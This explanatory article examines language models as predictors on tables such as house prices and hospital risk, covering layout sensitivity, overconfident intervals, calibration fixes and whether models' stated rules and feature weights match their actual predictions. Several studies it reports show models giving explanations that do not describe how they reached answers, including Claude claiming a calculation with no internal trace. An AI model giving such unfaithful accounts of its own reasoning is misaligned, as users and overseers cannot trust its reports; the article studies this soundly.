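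Averaging over even a few column orders helps more than repeating one prompt. In the example above, the average of four runs with the same column order still typically deviates by about 12,300 euros from the average over all orders, because repetition does not reduce the 12,000 euros due to layout. Using four random orders instead reduces the deviation to 6,500 euros. Developers of tabular foundation models also use this method. *TabPFN-MT* (2026), for example, averages over up to 32 versions of a table, some with rotated columns.

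Averaging can also improve accuracy. In the table with two houses, the averaged estimates are 305 and 405, and the mean absolute error falls from 15 to 5. The error of an average is never larger than the average error of the separate layouts, but it can be larger than the error of the best layout. Averaging also doesn't remove any error that all layouts share. When Zhang and colleagues combined the answers from five formats, six of their seven models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points higher. Most of the gain came from no longer relying on the bare list of values, the weakest format for those models. Switching to the best single format worked about as well.

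A simpler option is to sort the columns by a fixed rule, such as alphabetically, before every prompt. Everyone who follows the rule sends the columns in the same order, so column order can no longer cause disagreement between users. But the estimate is still arbitrary, because a different rule could give a different number.

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius would not accept averaging as a real solution. They concede that combining several prompts or models may produce good predictions, but argue that a method that learns from data should be able to identify what is irrelevant. A steadier and more accurate estimate may be enough for someone who only needs a price. The objection matters more to a researcher who wants to treat the estimate as evidence of a relationship in the data, since a different column order might have suggested a different relationship.

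## Does the model know how uncertain its estimate is?

An estimate of 290,000 euros is of little use to a buyer who can't tell whether it is likely to be off by 10,000 euros or by 100,000. A language model's uncertainty can be measured in three ways. The simplest is to ask the model for an interval that should contain the price with 90% probability or, for a yes-or-no outcome, for a probability. A user can also send the same prompt many times and see how widely the answers vary. Someone with access to the token probabilities, or to the activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the prompt), can obtain the distribution of answers directly from them.

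These methods can give different results. In the first section's example, the middle 90% of the model's possible answers lies between 280,000 and 300,000 euros. Sampling and token probabilities would both give this range because they describe the same distribution. But a model asked how uncertain it is generates two new numbers, which need not match that distribution and could be, for example, "250,000 to 350,000".

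### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose a model states a 90% interval for each of 20 houses, and 12 of the intervals contain the sale price. Coverage is then 60% instead of the stated 90%. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since 12 or fewer intervals would contain the price in only about one in 2,400 such tests if the true coverage were 90%. A model whose intervals miss too often is overconfident. But 20 houses are too few to measure coverage precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

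High coverage is easy to achieve with useless intervals, because a range from zero to a billion euros contains every house price. The Winkler score therefore combines coverage with width:

$$\text{score}=\text{width}+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times\text{distance by which the interval misses}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and lower scores are better. If the house sells for 300,000 euros, the interval from 280,000 to 310,000 scores 30 (in thousands) and the interval from 250,000 to 350,000 scores 100. If it sells for 320,000, the narrow interval misses by 10 and scores 30 + 20 × 10 = 230, while the wide one still scores 100.

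Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of death of 30% should die. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual rate across groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and 15 die, and another 100 have a predicted risk of 50% and 30 die, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.20 and the ECE is 0.125. A model that predicts the hospital's average death rate for every patient has an ECE of zero and is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell patients apart.

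### Intervals that are too narrow

In their property study, Geerts and colleagues asked the language model for an interval with 90% coverage after each price estimate, in the same conversation. LightGBM's intervals came from conformal prediction, which sets the width according to past errors. The table shows the coverage, with the average width in brackets, in thousands of dollars, euros or yuan.

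| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% (98) | 25.8% (65) | 40.3% (74) | 1.2% (514) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% (183) | 51.4% (157) | 64.0% (152) | 3.6% (1,093) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% (220) | 36.7% (193) | 46.8% (262) | 10.8% (1,625) |
| LightGBM | 90.5% (316) | 90.5% (317) | 86.2% (211) | 85.1% (1,900) |

GPT-4o-mini gave the most accurate prices of the three language models in King County and Flanders, but its intervals had the lowest coverage in every market. In Flanders they were about a fifth as wide as LightGBM's.

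Intervals can be in the wrong place as well as too narrow. In Barcelona, Llama 3.2 3B's intervals were wider on average than LightGBM's but still missed more than half of the prices, so many of them must have been in the wrong place. GPT-4o-mini's intervals in Beijing probably were too. Its errors there averaged 41% of the price with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points, so few of its estimates can have been close. This pattern suggests that the model got the general price level wrong, and a modest interval around such an estimate will almost always miss.

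These models are old, but newer ones are overconfident too, at least on related questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly improve coverage. Asking for a complete distribution may not help much either. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tried this with six leading models and found their distributions about as informative as five observations from the real data.

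The confidence level a user requests may have little effect on how often the model's interval contains the true answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions whose answer is a power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%. One explanation they propose is that each reply reflects only part of the model's distribution and leaves out the extremes. That would explain why coverage doesn't rise with the requested confidence level, but not errors in the general price level.

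They also built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, which raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% for the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. The Winkler score improved for the 95% and 99% intervals but got worse for the 90% ones, where the extra coverage didn't make up for the extra width. This method was easy to apply because each answer was a short whole number. It would be harder to apply to house prices, which have several tokens, because it would require calculating the probabilities of many continuations.

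### The spread of the answers is not the error

For open-weight models, there may be a shortcut. Piskorz and colleagues, who predicted the order of magnitude of Llama-2-7B's answers from its activations, trained a similar small network, called a probe, to predict their spread. The probe estimates seven quantiles, which are values that a given share of the answers falls below. For the quantile at level $\tau$, its training loss is

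$$\text{loss}=\max\big(\tau(y-q),\,(1-\tau)(q-y)\big)$$

where $q$ is the probe's estimate and $y$ is one sampled answer. At $\tau=0.95$, an answer that is 10 above $q$ costs 9.5 and one that is 10 below costs only 0.5. The average loss is therefore smallest when 95% of the answers lie below $q$.

On artificial time series, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's answers. They contained 82.1% on real series from datasets the probe was not trained on, and the intervals of a probe trained only on artificial series contained 67.7% on real ones. Another probe, trained to predict the mean answer, predicted the next value in the series as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers. But each language model needs its own probe, and only the provider can build one for a closed model.

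But $y$ in the formula is one of the model's own answers, not the true next value, and the coverage figures are also based on the model's answers. The intervals therefore describe what the model is likely to answer. If a model always answers 200,000 euros for a house that sold for 300,000, a perfect probe will predict a spread of zero even though the error is 100,000 euros.

Sampling has the same limitation. In Güler and colleagues' study of burn photographs, random variation accounted for only 9% of Claude Fable 5's squared error, so the typical deviation between runs was about 30% of the typical error (the square root of 0.09). An interval based on repeated answers would have been far too narrow, and at temperature zero it would have almost no width.

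The spread could still be a useful warning if the answers vary more for houses on which the model makes larger errors. Piskorz and colleagues don't test this, because they compare only the probe's point estimates with true values, not its intervals. A user who knows some of the true prices can check by comparing the spread with the error for each of those houses.

### Probabilities from survey and hospital records

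Most of the evidence from tables of real records concerns yes-or-no outcomes. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models ten facts about a person from a US census survey and asked whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars. They obtained a probability in two ways, by reading the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" in a multiple-choice question and by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1.

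Estimates taken from token probabilities were too close to 50% for the original models and too close to 0% or 100% for the versions trained to follow instructions. Asking the instruction-trained versions to state a probability usually improved their calibration. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the ECE from 0.24 to 0.05 but made its ranking of people slightly worse. By comparison, XGBoost, trained on 1.5 million records, had an ECE of almost zero. For intervals, however, Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's token probabilities gave better coverage than the intervals it stated. Neither method is therefore reliably better, and results for probabilities may not apply to intervals.

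Token probabilities become nearly useless as a measure of uncertainty if the model reasons in writing first. In Jang and colleagues' *TRIAGE* test on intensive-care deaths, the probability of gpt-oss-120b's most likely answer varied between 50% and 100% when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned first, that probability was at least 99.98% for all 3,228 patients. In 71.7% of cases the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, so the model only had to repeat it. The same should happen with prices, since a model that has just written "about 290,000" will almost certainly answer 290,000.

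Jang and colleagues trained a small model to write the case for survival and the case for death, with no verdict, and then read the risk from the answer token. After ordinary fine-tuning, the mean ECE on five intensive-care datasets was 0.180. A second stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs it generates, reduced this to 0.038. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement, because its reward mainly concerned whether patients who had the outcome received higher risks than those who didn't. The second stage also continued to train the answer token on the known outcomes, which directly rewards accurate probabilities. The result shows that a language model can learn to give calibrated risks from thousands of labelled patients, but not that prompting alone can produce them.

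### When local data are enough to correct the uncertainty

A much cheaper correction sometimes works. *MedJev* tested a model of the same name that returns probabilities without writing text. It ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average predicted risk was 31.2% and only 2.6% of the patients died. Platt scaling corrects such errors with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted to local cases with known outcomes:

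$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

With $a=1$ and $b=-2.83$, for example, a risk of 31.2% becomes 2.6% and a risk of 80% becomes 19%. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the patients stays the same. In *MedJev*, this correction reduced the ECE from 0.286 to 0.007.

Fifty labelled patients were enough to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) to about 0.03, which is about what predicting a risk of zero for everyone would give (0.026). Fifty patients include only one or two deaths on average, too few to show whether the high predicted risks are accurate.

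Conformal prediction makes a similar correction to intervals. In Epstein and colleagues' version, the user asks the model for intervals for houses with known prices that are not in the prompt. For each house, the user calculates how far the price lies outside the interval, using a negative number if it lies inside. With 20 houses and a target of 90%, the user sorts these distances and takes the 19th smallest, because 0.9 × (20 + 1) rounds up to 19. If that distance is 45,000 euros, every new interval is widened by 45,000 euros at each end, so an interval of 280,000 to 310,000 euros becomes 235,000 to 355,000. If the new houses come from the same population as the 20, the new intervals will contain the price at least 90% of the time on average. The method needs at least nine known houses for 90% intervals and 99 for 99% intervals.

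Adding the same amount to every interval is crude when some homes cost a hundred times as much as others. Hobor and colleagues instead adjusted each interval in proportion to its stated width, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Geerts and colleagues did not correct the language models' intervals because they thought conformal prediction required access to a model's internals. But both of these adjustments need only the model's answers and some known outcomes.

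Recalibration on local data is enough when the model already distinguishes high cases from low ones and the new cases resemble those used to fit the correction. Recalibration can't repair a poor ranking. MedJev's AUROC for predicting hospital admission at emergency triage was 0.745 before and after recalibration, while XGBoost matched it with about 200 labelled patients and reached 0.809 with more. The correction also applies only to the task it was fitted on. When *MedJev* applied a correction fitted on medical exam questions to a set of diagnostic cases, the ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.112. For the same reason, a user should keep the prompt and its layout unchanged after fitting the correction. Changing markets also make calibration harder. In Beijing, even LightGBM's intervals fell short of 90% coverage, although Geerts and colleagues used a version of conformal prediction designed for changes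 over time.

A correction that works on average can still be wrong for particular groups. In Cruz and colleagues' survey data, one Mixtral model's estimated probability of high income was on average 0.17 lower for Black people than for Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income. A single correction for everyone would leave most of that gap. Correcting each group separately could close it, but only with enough known outcomes in every group.

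## Do the rules a model states reproduce its own predictions?

A language model that has estimated a house price can also give a rule for it, such as "50,000 dollars plus 150 per square foot plus 10,000 per bedroom". This is a self-explanation, a model's own account of how it reached its answer. A self-explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. The price rule is plausible because larger houses usually cost more, but its plausibility is not evidence that the model used it.

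### Applying the rule to new houses

A rule with numbers in it is easy to test. A user first gives the model example houses with their prices and asks only for its estimates of the prices of some other houses. These shouldn't be among the examples, because the model could copy their prices from the prompt. In a separate chat with the same examples, the user asks for the rule, then applies it to the other houses in a spreadsheet and compares the results with the model's estimates.

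Here are four imaginary houses, with prices in dollars:

| House | Square feet | Bedrooms | Stated rule | Model's estimate | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 195,000 | 190,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2 | 250,000 | 255,000 | 270,000 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 3 | 320,000 | 350,000 | 340,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 3 | 380,000 | 450,000 | 440,000 |

For house 2, the rule gives 50,000 + 150 × 1,200 + 10,000 × 2 = 250,000. For house 4, it gives 50,000 + 300,000 + 30,000 = 380,000. The rule comes within $5,000 of the model's estimates for the two small houses but is $70,000 below the estimate for the largest one, so it doesn't describe how the model prices large houses.

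The rule and the estimates come from separate chats so that neither can influence the other. If the model writes the rule first in the same chat, it may calculate its estimates from the rule, and the test then shows only that it can do the arithmetic. If it writes the estimates first, it can make up a rule to fit them. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes training models to describe their own behaviour correctly, uses the same separation, so the model does not see its behaviour when describing it or the description when acting.

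Some disagreement between the stated rule and the model's predictions is normal. If the model's estimates for the same house vary by 5,000 dollars between identical prompts, that variation could explain the gaps for houses 1 and 2, but not the gap of 70,000 dollars. The stated rule can also vary between runs, so a rule from one reply is weak evidence for or against a match with the model's predictions.

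### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

In the table, the rule's predictions differ from the model's estimates by an average of $27,500. Only this gap shows whether the rule describes the model. The average errors in predicting sale prices are $28,750 for the rule and $13,750 for the model.

The three figures constrain one another, though. As with two layouts of the same table, the average gap between the rule and the estimates must be at least the difference between their average errors and at most the sum, so here it lies between 15,000 and 42,500. If the rule and the estimates are both accurate, they must nearly agree, and if only the estimates are accurate, they must disagree. If both are inaccurate, these limits narrow the possible range very little. With errors of 50,000 each, the gap could be anything from zero to 100,000. The same limits hold for classification, with error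 rates in place of average errors.

### Twenty rules drawn as maps

Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for its rules on the 20 two-column classification tasks described earlier. For each task, Claude received 160 points with known classes and 40 new ones. In a single reply, it had to classify the new points and give an explanation in words and a short Python formula. The researchers used the formula to draw the boundary between the classes, then judged from the drawings whether the predictions and the rule matched the true pattern.

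| Predictions fit the data | Rule fits the data | Tasks | Do rule and predictions agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Broadly |
| Yes | No | 4 | No |
| No | No | 10 | Unknown |

Garnelo and Czarnecki point out that the explanation failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. A rule that doesn't match the data may still describe the model's predictions. This is impossible in the four tasks where only the predictions fitted the data, but possible in the other ten, where neither did. Suppose the classes form a spiral, and the stated rule is "class 1 if the first value is positive". If all 40 predictions follow this rule, both are wrong about the spiral, but the rule describes the predictions perfectly.

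The paper's introduction describes Claude as stating rules that its own predictions do not follow, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. To find out how often that happened, someone would have to apply each formula to the 40 new points and count how many of Claude's answers it reproduces. Garnelo and Czarnecki collected both the formulas and the answers but report no such count. Such a count would also make the four clear cases more precise, because a boundary can look wrong in a drawing and still put most of the 40 points in the right class.

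The required format may have caused some of the mismatches. On tasks like these, Claude's predictions resembled those of methods that classify a point by its neighbours. A short formula in two coordinates can't express such a procedure, because the formula would have to include the known points. Asking for a price per square foot creates the same problem if the model estimated the price by comparing similar houses. The explanations in words didn't have this limit, but the researchers drew the boundaries from the formulas.

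Claude also wrote the predictions and the rule in the same reply, which should have made it easier for them to agree. This makes the four mismatches more striking, but they come from one model and one reply per task.

### Regressions written out in full

A model's numerical estimate can also differ from its explanation. When Vacareanu and colleagues left out the instruction to return only a number, some models justified their answers before giving them. The paper includes four such replies from Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model.

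In one of them, the true outcome came from a complicated formula with four inputs. Claude wrote out a linear regression, from the mean of each column to a weight for each feature. It ended by multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding the four products (1,104.9, 1,088.5, 840.8 and 809.0) to a constant of −227.5.

Claude gave the total as 436.60, but its formula gives about 3,616. (Vacareanu and colleagues give 4,070.70, which is the result without the constant's minus sign.) The correct answer was 434.54, so Claude's number was almost right even though its formula gave more than eight times that.

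A slip in the final addition doesn't explain this, and the constant was also wrong. Claude's own means and weights give a constant of about −3,512, and with that constant the formula gives 331. The formula doesn't give 436.60 with either constant. But an error of two is normal for Claude's direct estimates on this dataset, which missed by 6.4 on average, so Claude most likely estimated the number much as it would have without the regression.

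Another reply shows the opposite pattern. The outcome followed a rising line with oscillations, and Claude stated the rule "0.9102 × input + 12.1615". For an input of 31.34, this rule gives 40.69, exactly the answer Claude gave with it. The correct value was 30.86, and when the researchers asked only for a number, Claude answered 30.91. The rule would therefore seem perfectly faithful if judged on this reply alone, but it misses the direct estimate by almost ten. Asking for the explanation changed the prediction and made it much worse.

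In a simpler task, Claude multiplied the input by 39.8. Its rule and answer agreed, and both were nearly correct. In the remaining reply, its stated method was to average the outcomes of the two nearest examples, numbers 50 and 54, although the prompt contained only 50 examples. These four replies were selected and came from one old model, so they show that such mismatches happen but not how often.

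### How often can models state the rule?

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, studied this more systematically, though only for classification. Their rules were simple, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and the inputs were strings of five words or numbers labelled "True" or "False". They first checked that a model classified according to the rule, including on inputs altered to catch a model following a slightly different rule, such as "parisian" where the rule requires "paris". Then they asked the model to state the rule in its own words.

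With labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 72% of cases, GPT-3 in 7% and a smaller model, Curie, in 1%. These figures cover only the three types of rule on which each model classified best. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly for ten types of rule. It failed in all 200 cases when asked to state the rule, so it had evidently learned to apply patterns that it couldn't put into words. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten types.

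GPT-4's much better score does not show that it had any insight into its own computation, because the prompt that asked for the rule contained the same labelled examples and GPT-4 could have worked the rule out from them from scratch. Sherburn and colleagues treat a correct rule as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. With house prices, a model can likewise derive a sensible price per square foot from ten examples, whether or not it uses that figure in its estimates. One check is to ask a different model for a rule based on the same ten houses. If that rule matches the first model's estimates just as well, the user learns nothing special about the first model from the rule it stated.

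Most of this work dates from before June 2023, and newer evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behaviour, with and without its self-explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend among commercial models.

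That result concerns decisions rather than numerical estimates, and explanations that are informative on average can still be wrong about the factor a user most needs to know about. When one model had to decide whether a car should swerve, swapping the pedestrians' genders changed its choice, contrary to its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

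### A rule that matches may not be the rule in use

Many different rules can produce the same outputs. In the table of four houses, the formula "237 dollars per square foot minus 26,000" comes within 4,000 dollars of every estimate, much closer than the stated rule, without using the number of bedrooms. A formula that includes bedrooms could fit just as well, because the larger houses in the table mostly have more of them, so the close fit doesn't show that the model ignores bedrooms. Only estimates for unusual houses, such as one with 2,000 square feet and a single bedroom, could distinguish between the two formulas.

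Sherburn and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of new inputs, including unusual ones. They concede that a model whose answers all fit the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" could be following "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appeared in the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues are stricter and require the explanation to reflect the process behind the decision.

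Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case that meets the first standard and fails the second. It traces the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model, as the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path approximates the total as about 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and the two results combine to give 95.

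When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives the right total for any pair of numbers, so as long as Claude adds correctly, comparing its answers with the method's cannot reveal that it calculates differently. Anthropic suggests that the explanation and the calculation differ because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

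At least one explanation passed this kind of check. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found its stated intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its internal computation. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. A missing trace is therefore weaker evidence than a positive finding, such as the two paths in the addition.

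Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations can be faithful at all, partly because they hold that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. That claim is too strong when the explanation follows the answer in the same chat, because the model can still draw on the internal state it computed while reading the row, which contains some of the relevant information. But the addition example suggests that training doesn't reliably teach a model to use this information.

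Any rule that has matched the model's estimates for similar houses can be used to predict roughly what it will answer for the next one. But a rule has to describe how the model actually produces its estimates if it is to show whether the model uses the neighbourhood, or what it will answer for a very unusual house.

A user can also fit a formula to the model's outputs instead of relying on its own account, as in the example with 237 dollars per square foot. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, automated this with a program that searches for short formulas, and used it to find systematic errors in a language model's arithmetic. They also describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which networks trained on planetary motion predicted it accurately, but the formulas fitted to those predictions were not Newton's law of gravitation and differed from one sample to the next. Accurate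 estimates of house prices are similarly poor evidence that a model has found a correct general rule for them.

### Making the rule part of the prompt

Another approach is to write the rule first and have the model predict from it. Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, use a language model in two roles. The learner receives the written rule $\theta$ and one input $x$, and returns a prediction:

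$$\hat y=f(x;\theta)$$

At each step, the optimiser receives the current rule and ten inputs with their predictions and correct outcomes, then writes a better rule. The rule has the same role as the weights in linear regression, but it is ordinary text. The learner never receives the training data, so anything it gains from them must come through the rule.

The simplest experiment used Llama 3 70B and 100 points that followed the line $y = 3x + 4$ with some noise. The initial text described the task only as predicting one number from another. After one step, the optimiser had introduced a straight line. In later steps it compared predictions with outcomes and adjusted the slope and the constant, and by step 15 the rule was $y = 3.34x + 3.28$. For inputs between 0 and 2, the range of the data, this is within 0.72 of the true line.

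Xiao and colleagues compared the method with ordinary prompting, in which the same model received all 100 points as examples. The mean squared error was 0.12 with the written rule and 0.38 with the examples. On a curve, $y = 3x^2 + x + 2$, it was 2.38 with the rule and 62.96 with the examples. The results varied considerably between runs. In one failed run on the curve, the optimiser settled on a straight line and tried no other form. All the tasks were small, with fewer than 200 training points and mostly one or two inputs.

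A rule obtained in this way replaces the model's direct estimates with estimates of a different kind, so it does not explain the direct ones. It explains the new estimates only if the learner follows it.

### Does the model follow a written rule?

A model largely follows a rule it is given if the rule is simple and exact. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama 3 the rule $y = 3.34x + 3.28$ in six versions, including the bare equation, a description without mathematical notation, a poem and a translation into Literary Chinese. Over ten runs of each version, the predictions were accurate on average for all six, but varied slightly more for the poem and the Chinese text.

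Vaguer rules leave more to the model:

| Rule in the prompt | Predictions by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|
| None | A line with a slope of about 1, less consistent further from zero |
| "A linear relationship with a positive slope" | A similar slope, more consistent |
| Output = b + a × input, with no values given | A slope of about 1, less consistent for inputs above 1 |
| The same, with a from 0 to 6 and b from 0 to 8 | Close to a = 3 and b = 4 |
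| The same, with a from 2 to 4 and b from 3 to 5 | Close to a = 3 and b = 4, more consistent |

When the rule gave only a range, Llama 3 tended to use the middle of it, although the rule didn't require that. With a from 0 to 6 and b from 0 to 8, an input of 2 could give any output from 0 to 20, but using the middle of each range gave about 10. A reader who knew only the written rule could not have predicted this answer, and another language model might choose a different value. A house-price rule such as "about 150 dollars per square foot, more in good areas" also leaves the exact prediction open.

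An exact rule can also be too hard to carry out. Given the function $\sin(x)$, Llama 3 was accurate only for inputs between about −2 and 2, and GPT-4o only between about −2.5 and 5. Describing the function in words instead of giving the symbol made both models more accurate. So a model can fail to reproduce its rule because it miscalculates, even if it is applying only that rule. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation for other tasks. It accurately predicted the error rates of three leading models on eight tasks from just two numbers, one of which represents a small amount of noise per token.

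Running code removes the calculation errors. On data from $y = \sin(x) + 2$, Xiao and colleagues measured these mean squared errors:

| Method | Inputs from −3 to 3 | Inputs from 3 to 6 and from −6 to −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 0.5840 |
| Llama 3 with a written rule | 0.7385 | 11.1735 |
| Llama 3 with a written rule and Python | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Without Python, Llama 3 did worse than always guessing 2, which would have had an error of about 0.52 in both ranges. With Python, its error was about what rounding to two decimals would cause. Part of the improvement came from a better rule rather than better arithmetic, because Llama 3 also had Python available while learning. The predictions made with Python are also no longer direct estimates, because a program calculates them.

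A house-price rule would be a harder test than these artificial functions, because what the model learned about house prices in training may conflict with the rule. A user can check whether the model follows the rule by changing one number in it. If 150 dollars per square foot becomes 200, the price of the house with 1,200 square feet and two bedrooms should rise from 250,000 to 310,000 dollars. If the model's answer barely changes, it is relying on its training rather than on the rule in the prompt.

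This check works only for rules that imply a definite number. Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o learn written rules for recognising pneumonia in X-ray images, and it classified 74% of 100 test images correctly, compared with 48% with ordinary prompting. One of these rules mentioned signs such as acute infection. A doctor can judge whether such signs make medical sense, but can't calculate a prediction from the rule to compare with the model's answer for a particular image. A price formula is easy to calculate, and a user who trusts it can use a spreadsheet instead of the model.

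## Can a model say how much each feature counted?

A user who doesn't need a complete formula may still want to know whether the floor area or the age mattered more to an estimate. A language model will readily answer, for example, that area counted most and age only a little. The user can check this by changing the features and seeing how far the estimates move.

### Regressing the estimates on the features

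Suppose a model estimates the prices of four imaginary houses, each in a separate chat. The houses differ only in area and age, and the estimates are in thousands of euros:

| | 5 years old | 25 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square metres | 270 | 250 |
| 140 square metres | 350 | 310 |

The user can fit a linear regression to these numbers, with the model's estimates as the target instead of sale prices. The two larger houses average 330 and the two smaller ones 260, a difference of 70 for 40 square metres, or 1.75 per square metre. The older houses average 280 and the newer ones 310, so each year takes off 1.5. The fitted formula is

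estimate = 107.5 + 1.75 × area − 1.5 × age

This formula misses each of the four estimates by 5. Being 20 years older lowers the small house's estimate by 20 but the large one's by 40, and a single weight for age can't produce both drops.

The two weights are similar in size but can't be compared directly, because one is per square metre and the other per year. To compare them, the user can multiply each by how much the feature typically varies in the table. If area has a standard deviation of 30 square metres and age one of 10 years, the results are 52.5 and 15, so area counts 3.5 times as much as age. A self-report that gives roughly this ratio describes the model's behaviour well.

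Psychologists have long used this method, called policy capturing, to study human judgement. They estimate a person's weights from many judgements and compare them with the weights the person reports. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people value in AI responses, such research finds that people have real but partial insight into their own weights. The two sets of weights may also differ because the person judges inconsistently or responds to something the researcher didn't measure. A language model could likewise respond to a combination of age and location that suggests a need for renovation, and a regression on separate columns would miss that effect.

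The weights can be very stable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted them to the verdicts of language models that compare pairs of texts. When the weights were fitted separately to two halves of a model's verdicts, their reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986. But the paper warns that such weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

### SHAP values

A regression gives each feature one weight for the whole table. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead divides a single estimate among the features. It starts from a reference house and replaces its features one at a time with those of the house being estimated.

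Take the house with 140 square metres and an age of 25 years, which the model puts at 310. The reference is the house with 100 square metres and an age of 5 years, at 270. The effect of each change depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Effect of area | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| Area first | 350 − 270 = +80 | 310 − 350 = −40 |
| Age first | 310 − 250 = +60 | 250 − 270 = −20 |
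| Average (SHAP value) | +70 | −30 |

The SHAP values add up to 40, exactly the difference between the two estimates. For $M$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-f(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

where $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of features that change before $i$ in order $\pi$, and $f$ is the model's estimate after those changes.

The values depend on the reference. If the reference had been the 5-year-old house with 140 square metres, area would have a SHAP value of zero and age a value of −40. Researchers therefore usually average over several reference rows. To rank the features for a whole table, they average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many rows.

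SHAP needs many estimates. Twenty features can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so researchers sample only a few orders. Even with four orders and five reference rows, a table with 21 features requires 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 prompts for every row explained. Any random variation between runs also affects the SHAP values.

### Agreement with a different model

In their study of property prices, Geerts and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to name the five features that had most influenced its prediction. They compared its answers with the five features with the highest SHAP values in their LightGBM model. The lists largely agreed on characteristics of the property itself, such as its size. But LightGBM also relied heavily on the coordinates, which GPT-4o-mini named only in Barcelona. In Beijing, LightGBM also relied on the date, which GPT-4o-mini left out.

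The agreement with LightGBM's SHAP values shows only that the language models' explanations are plausible, because those values describe LightGBM and anyone who knows a little about houses would list floor area. It doesn't establish that the language models are trustworthy, although the abstract presents it as confirming this. Geerts and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their methods section, where they leave tests of faithfulness to future work.

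Disagreement with LightGBM is not evidence against faithfulness either. In Beijing, the coordinates helped LightGBM a great deal, and GPT-4o-mini was far less accurate than LightGBM. GPT-4o-mini may have made little use of location, in which case its list was faithful where it differed from LightGBM's.

Location could also have affected the estimates through the example houses in each prompt. These houses were nearby, so they gave GPT-4o-mini information about prices in the neighbourhood even if it didn't use the coordinates. No list of features shows this effect, and SHAP values for GPT-4o-mini itself would also leave it out unless the researchers chose new examples each time they changed the location.

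### The models' own SHAP values on financial tables

Two 2025 studies, by largely the same researchers, compared language models' explanations with SHAP values for the same models. In both, the model was given one row and no examples, and wrote a probability between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. These are therefore classification tasks with numerical answers.

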